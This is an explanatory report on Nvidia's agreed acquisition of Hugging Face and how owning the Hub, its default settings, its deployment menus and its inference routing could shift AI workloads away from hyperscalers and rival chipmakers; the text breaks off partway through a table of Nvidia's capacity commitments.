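# How Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could affect cloud providers and rival chipmakers

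## What is Nvidia buying, and who relies on it?

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. AI developers publish their work there and download other people's, much as programmers share code on GitHub. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The purchase would give Nvidia control of a site where its rivals and many of its customers publish and find models. Analysts argued that August and September that Nvidia could use this control to influence where AI models run, at the expense of the large cloud companies and competing chipmakers. The deal had not closed by early December, so their argument is still a forecast.

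### Models, chips and clouds

A current AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Training sets those numbers, and inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both take enormous amounts of arithmetic, so anyone doing them at scale uses accelerators, chips built for that arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common accelerators, and AMD sells competing ones.

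OpenAI, Anthropic and other makers of closed models keep the weights of their best models private. Customers send in questions and get answers back, with little or no say over which chip runs the model. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on hardware they choose. (News coverage often calls these models "open source", though many of their developers keep the training data and code private.) Many thousands of users, rather than a few laboratories, therefore choose the chips and clouds for open-weight models, which makes it commercially important where those users look for models and what they find there.

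Nvidia is strong in software as well as chips. Developers wrote and tuned much of the world's AI software first for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs, and moving that software to another company's chip takes work. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip industry, says Nvidia built its position from the bottom up, starting with GPUs, then adding CUDA, and then networking and complete systems. Hugging Face would bring Nvidia closer to developers at the point where they decide which model to use and where to run it.

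Most users rent accelerators instead of buying them, often from a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google). The hyperscalers buy vast quantities of Nvidia's chips, but they also design custom chips for their own data centres, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which reduce how much they need to buy. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the results Nvidia filed on 17 November, customers in its "hyperscale" category accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue. If the deal hurts the hyperscalers, it will hurt customers who provide more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

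### The Hub, the libraries and the paid services

Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after an emoji (Forlini, 2026). Their first product, a chatbot for teenagers, did not find a market. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, the company changed direction in 2018, when it released a free software framework for building AI applications. The model-sharing site followed in 2020 and became the main product.

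Hugging Face's site, the Hub, stores models, datasets and Spaces, which are small applications that users have built to show what a model can do. Anyone can browse the public part and download from it for free.

The software libraries are free too. The best known, Transformers, gives developers one set of commands for loading and running many models, whoever made them. Those commands rely on back ends, the parts of the software that make it work on a particular kind of chip, and rival chipmakers care a good deal about how well Hugging Face maintains theirs. Earlier in 2026, Hugging Face bought GGML.ai, whose engineers specialise in running models efficiently and compressing them to fit on smaller machines.

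*Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) identified cloud services for AI development teams as Hugging Face's main source of revenue. Companies can pay for a private version of the Hub. They can also pay Hugging Face to run models for them, through either Inference Endpoints, which puts a chosen model on rented cloud machines, or Inference Providers, which passes each request to one of several outside companies that run the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face was already using Nvidia GPUs for its paid hosting.

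Suppose a bank wants a model to sort its customers' letters. Its engineers search the Hub, download three or four candidates and test them with Transformers. They can then run their chosen model in the bank's own data centre, rent accelerators from Amazon, or pay Hugging Face for an endpoint. Only the endpoint brings Hugging Face any hosting revenue. The company can therefore influence many decisions about AI while earning very little from most of them, which is essential to understanding the purchase price.

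### Who uses it, and who owned it

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). He wrote that more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators use the platform, and that they share more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. He added that more than 200,000 companies use it to find, evaluate, customise and deploy AI. These figures come from the buyer, and Huang did not define a user, so someone who downloaded one model last year may count the same as a bank that depends on the Hub every day.

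Companies that do depend on it use it for several jobs. StorageReview, which covers data-centre equipment, lists assessing models, managing the files that go with them, getting hold of datasets, and moving workloads from development into everyday use. (A workload is a training or inference job that someone has to place on particular hardware.)

Survey data suggest more modest use of Hugging Face than Huang's totals do. *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, cites surveys of enterprises that build their own AI applications. Between 27% and 29% obtained models through a hub or marketplace, the least used of the four channels in the survey, and that share barely changed over a year. The share going directly to a model's developer rose from 37% to 47% over the same period. About 14% used Hugging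 Face itself as a development platform, also with no growth. The surveys leave out the researchers and hobbyists who make up much of the Hub's user base, but enterprises are the customers who rent accelerators in bulk, and Hugging Face is one of several ways they get models.

Companies that publish models rely on the Hub to showcase them. Google puts its Gemma models there, and IBM its Granite models. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also have models on the site. Nvidia is a heavy user too. Huang described the company as the largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

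Several of these companies were also shareholders. In August 2023 Hugging Face raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Patience lists the investors as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Salesforce, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and IBM. They include most of the American accelerator industry and two of the three big hyperscalers. Each held a small stake in a platform they all used, and Nvidia was just one of the minority holders. Oddly, as Deutscher pointed out, part of Nvidia's money will go to AMD, Intel and Qualcomm in exchange for their stakes in a platform that their strongest competitor will then own.

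In late 2025, Hugging Face reportedly refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation, which would have given Nvidia roughly 7% of the company. Less than a year later, it agreed to sell Nvidia the whole company for nearly twice that valuation. According to Huang, Delangue approached him this time, while considering what Hugging Face should do next.

### The price and the terms

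In the last week of August 2026, Business Insider reported that several possible buyers were interested in Hugging Face. The business-software company Salesforce was reportedly among them before Nvidia became interested. On 26 August, The Information (2026) reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.9 billion. The two companies signed on 2 September, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, and announced the agreement the next day.

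Nvidia set out the terms in an 8-K, the form on which listed American companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hugging Face's shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, and Nvidia will set aside up to $1 billion in shares to retain Hugging Face's employees. Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators clear it. In the same filing, Nvidia committed to keeping the platform open and continuing to support other companies' chips. It also warned investors that government restrictions on Chinese AI models, which now account for much of the Hub's appeal, could materially harm Hugging Face's business.

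Hugging Face is a small business relative to its price. *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* (Estrada, 2026) puts revenue at roughly $150 million a year, which makes the price about 86 times revenue. Patience gave a range of $100 million to $150 million, up from about $50 million in 2024, and the low end would make the price 129 times revenue. Hugging Face has described itself as nearing profitability, so it does not yet make a profit. One of its sidelines, a robot duck on rollerblades launched in late August, brought in more than $5 million in five days, or about 3% of a year's revenue.

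Even if all of that revenue were profit, Nvidia would need 86 years at the present rate to earn its money back. If revenue tripled again, as the higher estimate suggests it did between 2024 and 2026, the price would still be nearly 29 times annual revenue. Estrada concluded that Nvidia values Hugging Face less for its current business than for its central place in open-source AI, and the price is hard to explain any other way.

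Nvidia's reasons for wanting that place are less clear. Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester told Deutscher that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press did, and could design its next chips accordingly. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) thought Nvidia wanted more competition to make models and cloud computing cheaper, so that more of the industry's profit would go to Nvidia. Patience suggested that Nvidia was also acting defensively, because a hyperscaler, or an AI laboratory building its own chips, might otherwise have bought the platform.

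Any of these could justify the price, because Nvidia is so large. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so the whole purchase costs about ten days' sales. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, an investment note on the deal, called it financially immaterial and strategically useful. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, so by a rough calculation, about $17 billion of extra chip sales would cover the purchase price, before tax and other expenses. Those sales equal around 4% of one year's data-centre revenue at the November rate, which is a very small change in demand if spread over several years.

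Nvidia could gain the extra sales at rivals' expense by steering the Hub's users towards its own chips. It could equally gain them without steering anyone, from a healthier supply of open-weight models, most of which already run on Nvidia hardware. The high price is good evidence that Nvidia expects its return to come from somewhere other than Hugging Face's revenue, but it fits both explanations equally well.

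### The deal in December 2026

In the weeks after the announcement, Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation. It did so on 11 November, and the company gave no reason in its filing, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks the promises attached to the deal. Huang had prominently championed open models, so it was unclear whether Nvidia's strategy would survive his departure. Delangue responded by restating his commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). On 23 November the board reinstated Huang with immediate effect, according to an Nvidia press release.

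None of this changed the timetable. Nvidia listed the agreement among its business highlights on 17 November, while Huang was out of office. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that on 4 December the companies were still aiming for the first half of 2027, and that Delangue said Nvidia's leadership changes had not derailed the plan. The deal still needed regulatory clearance.

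## How could the owner of Hugging Face influence where AI models run?

In late August 2026, when the deal was still a rumour, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester said in ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* that Nvidia already had GPUs, CUDA, networking and inference software. Hugging Face would strengthen Nvidia's position among developers and in the distribution of models, which would "strategically help shape where AI workloads are built and deployed". Dai expected this to put pressure on hyperscalers, companies that sell models and other hardware makers, but thought Nvidia had good reasons to keep the platform open.

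eWeek's *From GPUs to Models* (2026) also pointed out that Nvidia would enter customers' decisions earlier, before they had chosen any infrastructure. TechRepublic's *Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* (2026) argued that paid hosting would give Nvidia more chances to steer workloads to its own hardware. Vivek Arya, who covers chipmakers for Bank of America, spoke of "control of the town square", according to w.media's *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face* (2026). By late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

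To see how Nvidia might use this strong position, we can return to the bank that wants a model to sort its customers' letters and follow its engineers from the search page to a running machine.

### Finding a model

Hugging Face's owner controls the order in which engineers see models on the Hub's search page. In June 2026 the *Models* page listed 2,977,069 models, sorted by "Trending". That is too many to read through, so the order affects which models engineers find. Hugging Face does not seem to publish the formula. In a thread on the company's forum, *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, one user replied that it was probably not public. A new owner could therefore change the weighting without outsiders being able to prove it.

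The engineers can bypass the ranking by changing the sort order, filtering by task or size, or searching for a model they already know by name. They can also list models with a short program instead of using the website, as Hugging Face's *Search the Hub* explains.

Ranking mostly affects which model the bank picks, and it affects the choice of chip only through that model, mainly because of the model's size. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, which nearly fills a machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre GPUs. An owner that sells data-centre GPUs would gain if large models ranked a little higher, even if it favoured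 no particular developer.

The owner also designs the site's model filters. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) records a new one on 30 June, which shows only the models that fit a particular GPU, CPU or Apple chip. The filter currently helps Apple's customers as much as Nvidia's. But after the deal, Nvidia employees would be responsible for adding each new chip and estimating which models fit it. If they took six months to add AMD's latest chip, its buyers would have to work out for themselves which models they could run.

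### The model page and the sample code

A model's publisher writes the description on its Hugging Face page, but Hugging Face built nearly everything around it. Hugging Face's *Hardware* guide describes a "Hardware compatibility" panel that estimates, for models in certain file formats, whether each compressed version will run on the hardware saved in the visitor's profile. The page also links to software libraries, online notebooks and desktop applications that can run the model. Outside developers can register their own libraries, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists a label and a link on model pages among the benefits.

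Most visitors to a model's page on Hugging Face will copy the sample code. On the *test-hub-mixin* page, for a small test model, the code for loading the model is two lines long and doesn't specify a chip. Its `device_map="auto"` setting lets the software use whatever suitable hardware it finds. The page also links to two online notebook services, Colab and Kaggle, both owned by Google.

Nvidia could change "auto" to a setting that works only with CUDA, but it would gain little, because everyone would see the change and any engineer could reverse it by editing one word. How well "auto" works on a rival's chip depends on the back ends in the libraries. Neglecting those back ends would be much less visible than changing the default.

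### The deployment menu

The bank now has a model it likes and needs somewhere to run it. Many model pages have a "Deploy" button that opens a menu of services. Hugging Face's owner decides which services appear and in what order.

Two of the options send the bank to a hyperscaler. Since July 2026, a visitor has been able to choose "Deploy on SageMaker AI" and open the chosen model in Amazon's own tool for building and running models, where Amazon sets the defaults. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now integrates with Hugging Face for one-click model deployment* (2026), verified customers get immediate access to the G4dn, G5 and G6 machine families. All three use Nvidia GPUs. The announcement did not mention similar access to Amazon's own Trainium chips, so an Nvidia GPU is currently the easiest choice even on a route that a hyperscaler controls.

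Microsoft's option works in much the same way. The button leads to Microsoft Foundry, where the customer sets the type and number of machines. Hugging Face explains in its Azure guide that for some models the option is missing or reads "Request to add". Nvidia could make these buttons less prominent or remove them. The bank could then go directly to Foundry, which has its own catalogue of Hugging Face models. This would take the bank a few more minutes, but the hyperscaler would lose customers who had not already settled on a cloud.

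The owner has most control over Inference Endpoints, because there the bank rents the machine through Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's *Configuration* guide describes the procedure:

1. The customer picks a cloud: Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
2. The customer picks a type of processor: an ordinary CPU, a GPU, or Inferentia2, a chip that Amazon designed for inference.
3. The customer picks a region.
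4. The menu shows a tile for each available machine, with its memory and hourly price, and greys out any that are incompatible or unavailable.
5. The customer clicks on a tile, and can also change how the software on the machine starts up.

Hugging Face also recommends a machine for some models. On its page for Microsoft's *phi-4* model, it labels one Nvidia L40S at $1.80 an hour "suggested", explaining that this option has the best ratio of performance to price "for selected model and accelerator".

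That advice looks honest, because the L40S is the cheapest single Nvidia GPU Hugging Face rents out that can hold Phi-4 uncompressed. The model has about 14 billion parameters, which take up a little under 30 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The L40S has 48 gigabytes, while the cheaper Nvidia GPUs have 24 or less. However, the wording suggests that Hugging Face compares machines only within the type of accelerator the customer has already chosen. A single Inferentia2 chip has 32 gigabytes and costs $0.75 an hour, less than half the price of the L40S. The model might just fit, with very little memory left to run it. Whoever writes the recommendation decides whether to mention such an option.

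The choice of machines may matter more than the recommendation. Hugging Face offers Inferentia2 with either one chip or twelve, and the larger size costs $12 an hour, 16 times as much as the smaller. A customer who needs slightly more memory than one chip provides must pay for twelve or switch to a GPU. Nvidia's GPUs come in many more sizes. Hugging Face has published two versions of its *Pricing* page. Both list GPUs from Nvidia only, with none from AMD, and both list Microsoft's cloud only for CPUs. In one version, Inferentia2 is the only other accelerator. The version that circulated in June 2026 also lists Google's TPU v5e, from $1.20 an hour. Customers who want anything else have to ask, according to the FAQ in Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation*.

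The hardware menu on Hugging Face already favoured Nvidia while Hugging Face was independent, presumably because most customers want Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia therefore has few customers left to win there. The greater risk for rivals is that the menu stays as it is. An independent Hugging Face might have added AMD's GPUs once enough customers asked for them, but one owned by Nvidia would have less reason to.

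The bank can still leave at any point. It can download the weights and run them in its own building, or rent machines directly from Amazon, including ones with Trainium and Inferentia chips. Hugging Face's *Deploying on AWS documentation* describes tools for those chips. Other people's tutorials also influence the choice, and they can recommend Nvidia's chips without Nvidia owning anything. For example, the developers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, wrote a guide to Inference Endpoints whose worked example uses Amazon's cloud with an Nvidia L4.

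The owner thus has the most control over customers who pay Hugging Face for a machine, who are a very small part of the market. Hugging Face's total revenue of about $150 million a year equals roughly three hours of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the November rate. If Dai is right that the effect on workloads could be large enough for hyperscalers to notice, most of it would have to come from the free parts of the platform, where users can most easily ignore the owner's preferences.

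### Better placement for Nemotron

Nvidia publishes open-weight models under the name Nemotron. Patience suggested that owning the Hub would give these models better "shelf placement" against Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen than they could expect from a neutral host. Nvidia could promote Nemotron by adjusting the Hub's ranking, featuring it on the front page or using it in the examples.

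Nvidia's Nemotron models would need promotion on the Hub because they face strong Chinese competition. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's findings, reported that Chinese laboratories had produced the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026. The Hub's users also appear to like Chinese models. Qwen3.8-27B became the site's most-liked model on 16 September, after collecting more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to EconoTimes. Downloads are also concentrated among established publishers. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article from October 2025, found that the top 50 accounted for about 80% of all downloads. Many users probably arrive knowing which publisher they want, and a good spot on the front page does little to change their minds.

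Better placement would also help Nvidia's models more than its chip sales. If the bank picks Nemotron over Qwen, Alibaba loses a user. But the bank would probably have run Qwen on an Nvidia GPU too, since nearly every open model already runs on Nvidia hardware, as Patience noted. Better placement would therefore put pressure mainly on the companies Dai called model vendors, including Google with its Gemma models. It would affect rival chipmakers only if Nvidia tuned Nemotron so closely to its own GPUs that the models ran noticeably worse on other chips.

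### What Nvidia could learn from the data

Nvidia could also profit from the Hub without steering anyone, by watching what people download. Dai's colleague Naveen Chhabra, whom Deutscher quoted, expected this to give Nvidia a few weeks' notice of new trends. Patience thought Nvidia would often see demand for particular model sizes and workloads months before it led to GPU orders.

Anyone can already get some of this foresight. The Hub shows each model's likes and its downloads for the past month, and staff at both AMD and Nvidia can read the trending list. Publishers on a paid plan can see more detail through Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, but only for their own models and datasets. Owning Hugging Face would also give Nvidia the detailed records for every other publisher's. Those records might show, for instance, that interest in files prepared for a competitor's chips had doubled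 since the spring.

A few weeks' notice could help Nvidia decide which models to tune its software for first, though it would not change the design of a chip that takes years to develop. A few months' notice could help Nvidia plan production.

Download counts do not show which chip a model runs on or whether anyone has used the model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub's servers count requests for certain files, usually a small settings file that accompanies the weights, and that the user's machine sends no extra information. Even a request that only checks whether the file exists counts as a download. An automated test that runs every hour may therefore add hundreds of downloads a month, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to answer a million letters adds one.

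Download records give some indirect clues about where models run. For datasets, the Hub groups requests by IP address, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, and an address often shows whether a request came from Amazon's cloud or a university. File formats also help, since someone who downloads a model in the MLX format probably owns a Mac. But an address in Amazon's cloud doesn't show whether the machine has Nvidia GPUs or Trainium chips, which is what Nvidia would most like to know.

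Hugging Face also asks users directly what hardware they have. In *The 100 Most Popular Hardware Setups for AI Builders on Hugging Face*, its chief executive Delangue, posting as clem (2026), published results from 297,135 people who had filled in the hardware section of their profiles. The 100 most common setups covered 47% of them. Among people with those setups, Nvidia made 97.3% of the separate graphics cards, but only 43% of the group had such cards. Another 36% had machines with an integrated chip, nearly all of them Apple's. Delangue warned that the figures almost certainly under-represent cloud machines and shared clusters, the machines that matter for the hyperscalers.

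The company's own policy researchers found the same lack of information. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined which chips developers had used to train the 4,000 most downloaded models. The researchers had to search model descriptions, papers and code for hints, such as a mention of CUDA. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models and no sign of any chip for at least 40%. They described inference hardware as equally opaque.

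Inference Endpoints is the exception because Hugging Face bills those customers by the minute for a particular machine, so it must know which model runs on which chip. Nvidia would be able to see from those records how many customers choose Inferentia2 over a GPU of similar price, though only among the small group who rent this way.

### How many buyers the Hub reaches

Patience cited enterprise surveys by the research firm ETR that give a rough idea of the Hub's reach among businesses. A little over a quarter of respondents obtained models through a hub or marketplace, and about half as many used Hugging Face as a development platform. Patience gave no sample size, so small changes between surveys may mean nothing.

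Suppose that 28% of enterprises use a hub, that the hub is always Hugging Face, and that Nvidia's ownership leads one in ten of them to change hardware. Then

0.28 × 0.10 = 0.028,

or 2.8% of enterprises. With the 14% who use Hugging Face as a development platform, the answer is 1.4%.

The figure of one in ten hub users switching to Nvidia is invented and probably too high. Only customers who would otherwise have chosen another company's chip can switch. If four in five hub users would have used Nvidia anyway, one in ten of all users is half of the rest. Changing a default is unlikely to win over half of the people who had a reason to choose another chip.

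The 28% figure may also be too low. An enterprise that goes directly to Mistral or DeepSeek for an open-weight model may well download it from the Hub, where those companies publish their models. One that finds a Hugging Face model in Microsoft's catalogue may name Microsoft as its supplier. The surveys also leave out start-ups and researchers, who may pass their habits on to the larger companies that later hire them or buy from them.

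Even an accurate percentage of enterprises changing hardware wouldn't measure how much spending moves. If 97 enterprises each spend $1 million a year on accelerators and three others each spend $100 million, the total is $397 million. A survey would record a 3% change whether three of the small enterprises or the three large ones changed hardware, but less than 1% of the spending would move in the first case and 76% in the second. The venture-capital firm a16z found a similar gap when it surveyed chief information officers. 78% used OpenAI's models in production, but OpenAI received only about 56% of the spending.

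Nvidia would need extra chip sales worth around 4% of one year's data-centre revenue to repay the purchase price. The 2.8% can't be compared directly with that figure, because it counts a firm with one rented GPU the same as a firm with 10,000. The largest buyers employ specialists who test chips and negotiate prices, and a "suggested" label on a web page is unlikely to sway them. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from its hyperscale customers, who do not choose their chips from a menu on Hugging Face. Unless many more enterprises start to get their models from the Hub, the share of spending that Nvidia could move through rankings and defaults is therefore probably well below 2.8%, too little to come close to repaying the price within a year. Patience reached a similar view, and thought the case for the deal rested more on the influence Nvidia might build up later than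 on a channel that was not growing.

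## What would the deal change for cloud providers?

If the deal closes, Nvidia will own a company that rents machines from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and supplies models to their customers. All three buy huge quantities of Nvidia's chips while designing their own. Many smaller cloud companies, by contrast, mainly rent out Nvidia's GPUs, and some already get requests from Hugging Face's users. The deal could therefore help the smaller companies at the expense of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though there are reasons to think both groups would gain.

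### What the hyperscalers supply and receive

The hyperscalers supply the machines behind Inference Endpoints. When the bank from the earlier example rents a GPU this way, it pays Hugging Face, which pays the cloud company. The hyperscaler gets the business without having to find the customer. Nvidia could send some of that business elsewhere by adding other clouds to the service, such as CoreWeave. Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in 2026, according to eWeek.

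The lost revenue would matter little to the hyperscalers. According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the five largest will spend nearly $800 billion on capital investment this year. Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million equals less than two hours of that spending.

The hyperscalers also offer models from the Hub in their own catalogues and charge customers for the machines that run them. Nvidia could make this arrangement worse for them, for instance by taking longer to prepare new models for the catalogues. But most open-weight licences let anyone copy the files, so a hyperscaler could prepare the models itself or deal directly with their developers. Amazon already deals directly with Nvidia as a model developer. In August it agreed to offer Nvidia's Nemotron models on SageMaker and on Bedrock, its service for sending requests to models that Amazon hosts. Under the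 same agreement, Amazon will install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

Finally, Google and Microsoft publish their own open-weight models on the Hub, including Gemma and Phi. A developer who builds something with Gemma may later rent machines from Google to run it, so Google has a reason to want the model to be easy to find. A change in how the Hub ranks models could make Gemma harder to find there, but Google could still promote it to its own cloud customers.

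None of these ties gives Nvidia much power over a hyperscaler's existing customers. But an engineer who tries a model through Hugging Face before choosing a cloud, and likes the result, may never compare Amazon's prices with Google's.

### How Inference Providers handles a request

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are not on the list of companies that serve models through Inference Providers. The list in Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* has 18 entries: Baseten, Cerebras, Cohere, DeepInfra, Fal AI, Featherless AI, Fireworks, Groq, Novita, Nscale, OVHcloud, Public AI, Replicate, Scaleway, Together, WaveSpeedAI, Z.ai and Hugging Face's own service, HF Inference. They include the European cloud companies OVHcloud and Scaleway and the Chinese AI laboratory Z.ai.

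Suppose the bank wants an open-weight model to classify a letter but doesn't want to rent a whole machine. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The bank's program sends the letter to Hugging Face, with the name of the model and a password-like token that identifies the bank's account.
2. Hugging Face chooses a provider. By default it picks the one that produces the most tokens per second for that model. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) By adding a word to the model's name, the bank can ask for the cheapest provider instead, follow its own order of preference, or insist on a particular company.
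3. Hugging Face's software puts the request into the format that the provider expects and passes it on. If the choice is automatic and Hugging Face has flagged the first provider as unavailable, the request goes to another.
4. The provider runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer.
5. The bank pays Hugging Face the provider's normal rate. If it already has an account with the provider, it can use that instead, and the provider bills it directly.

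Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* states that the company adds no markup to providers' prices. Free users get 10 cents of credit a month, and paying subscribers get $2. Hugging Face therefore does not profit directly from sending a request to one provider over another, but an owner that sells chips to some of those providers might.

The providers use several kinds of hardware. Groq, which joined in 2025, uses a processor it designed itself, the Language Processing Unit (LPU), which Hugging Face (2025) described as a new type of processor. Cerebras also designs its own chips, each the size of a dinner plate. HF Inference has run mostly on CPUs since July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *HF Inference*, and handles small or older models. Most of the others run GPUs, chiefly Nvidia's.

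### Where an owner could tilt the choice

The default rule for choosing a provider matters most, because many users will never change it. In an earlier version of Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*, the default was the first available provider in the user's order of preference. The current default prioritizes speed. A new owner could change it again and give a good reason.

Nvidia might not need to change Hugging Face's rule for default traffic to benefit from it. Nvidia formed a partnership with Groq in 2025 and now sells the Groq 3 LPX, a system built on Groq's design. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that the system produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative on one benchmark. If providers get similar results in everyday use, those that buy the system will win much of the default traffic under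 today's rule. Cerebras, whose chips also compete on speed, would lose traffic to those providers. Since this would happen without anyone at Hugging Face favouring Nvidia, a regulator looking for a biased rule would not find one.

Nvidia would also control who gets onto the list. Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?* tells applicants to get in touch, connect their service to Hugging Face's software and take out a paid plan. Nvidia could easily delay some applications. Hugging Face (2026) announced that it had added Baseten as recently as 6 August, so providers can still join, and a company kept waiting would lose business to those already listed.

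Nvidia could tilt the choice most directly by becoming a provider itself. It could put GPUs behind HF Inference, which has largely left GPU work to other companies, and set a low price. Requests from users who ask for the cheapest provider would then go to Nvidia's machines, again with the routing rule applied honestly. Patience listed this among the things to watch for after the deal, along with favouritism towards providers whose software is tuned for CUDA.

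Users can protect themselves fairly easily. The bank can name its provider in every request, and the administrator of a paid company account can switch off unwanted providers. The bank can also send its requests directly to Together or Fireworks instead of through Hugging Face.

Patience called the traffic that Hugging Face sends to providers "meaningful" but gave no figure. NVIDIA says that Together alone now has annualized revenue of more than $1 billion. That is nearly seven times Hugging Face's revenue, so Together presumably finds most of its customers elsewhere. The comparison is rough, since Hugging Face may not count money that it only passes on. The payments company Stripe evidently expects this kind of service to grow. It recently paid more than $7 billion for OpenRouter, which also passes requests to outside providers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging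 Face for $12.9 billion, reports*.

### Why Nvidia gave up most of its own cloud service

Nvidia has tried to sell computing through Hugging Face before. In 2023 the two companies announced a service that would let Hugging Face's users train models on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud service. Each machine had eight A100 or H100 GPUs with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, according to CIO Influence's *NVIDIA and Hugging Face to Connect Millions of Developers*. A later service used DGX Cloud for inference, as Takahashi reported in *Hugging Face offers inference as a service powered by Nvidia NIM*.

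Nvidia ran DGX Cloud, its GPU rental service, in data centres owned by the large cloud companies, or hyperscalers. The hyperscalers bought GPUs from Nvidia and hosted the service on them, and Nvidia sold it to companies that might otherwise have rented from the hyperscalers. Patience says this caused friction with the hyperscalers, who bought most of Nvidia's GPUs, and that Nvidia scaled the service back through 2025. The revenue from renting out GPUs did not justify a dispute with its main buyers.

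Nvidia now tells smaller cloud providers that it does not compete with them. "We don't own a cloud ourselves," Kress said on 26 August, describing Nvidia as a neutral partner. News of the Hugging Face deal broke the same day. That would remain literally true after the purchase, because Hugging Face rents its machines, but Nvidia would once again be selling computing to the hyperscalers' potential customers.

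The hyperscalers' response to DGX Cloud is the best evidence of how they would react if Nvidia tried to turn Hugging Face into a large cloud business. They objected to the earlier service, and Nvidia backed down. They may have less power to object now, because Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. But they still account for more than half of its data-centre revenue, and the chip shortage will eventually end.

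### Could Hugging Face fill capacity that Nvidia has promised to pay for?

Nvidia has promised to pay for a lot of computing capacity that it may not need. Patience and Nolan suggested that Hugging Face could help Nvidia find users for it. Patience called Hugging Face a "release valve" that would not put Nvidia in direct competition with the hyperscalers.

The promises grew out of Nvidia's efforts to help neoclouds, younger cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in AI. A neocloud has to borrow heavily to build a data centre, and banks want to know that somebody will pay to use the machines. Nvidia now offers to guarantee payment for part of the data centre's capacity in return for a share of the neocloud's rental revenue above the guaranteed amount (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

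In an example with invented numbers, a data centre would earn $100 million a year if customers rented every machine. Nvidia guarantees the first $40 million and takes 20% of anything above it. If customers pay the full $100 million, Nvidia owes nothing and collects $12 million, on top of what it earned by selling the chips. If they pay only $25 million, Nvidia must pay the remaining $15 million of its guarantee. It would then be paying for idle machines, and could benefit if Hugging Face's users rented them.

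Most of Nvidia's commitments do not work like this, though. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* describes the position in July and August, and Tunguz's *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026) gives more recent figures from November. Some of the amounts below overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

| Commitment | Size | Could Hugging Face's users take up the capacity? |
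|---|---|---|
| Cloud service agreements, July | $29 billion | Only what Nvidia's own researchers do not use |
| Agreements directly with neoclouds, November | $32 billion | Yes, where the neocloud cannot find enough customers |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' data-centre leases, July | Up to $3.5 billion | Only if a neocloud defaults and Nvidia takes over the site |
| Guarantees for a campus in Ohio, August | Up to $105 billion | Probably not, because OpenAI is leasing it for 20 years |

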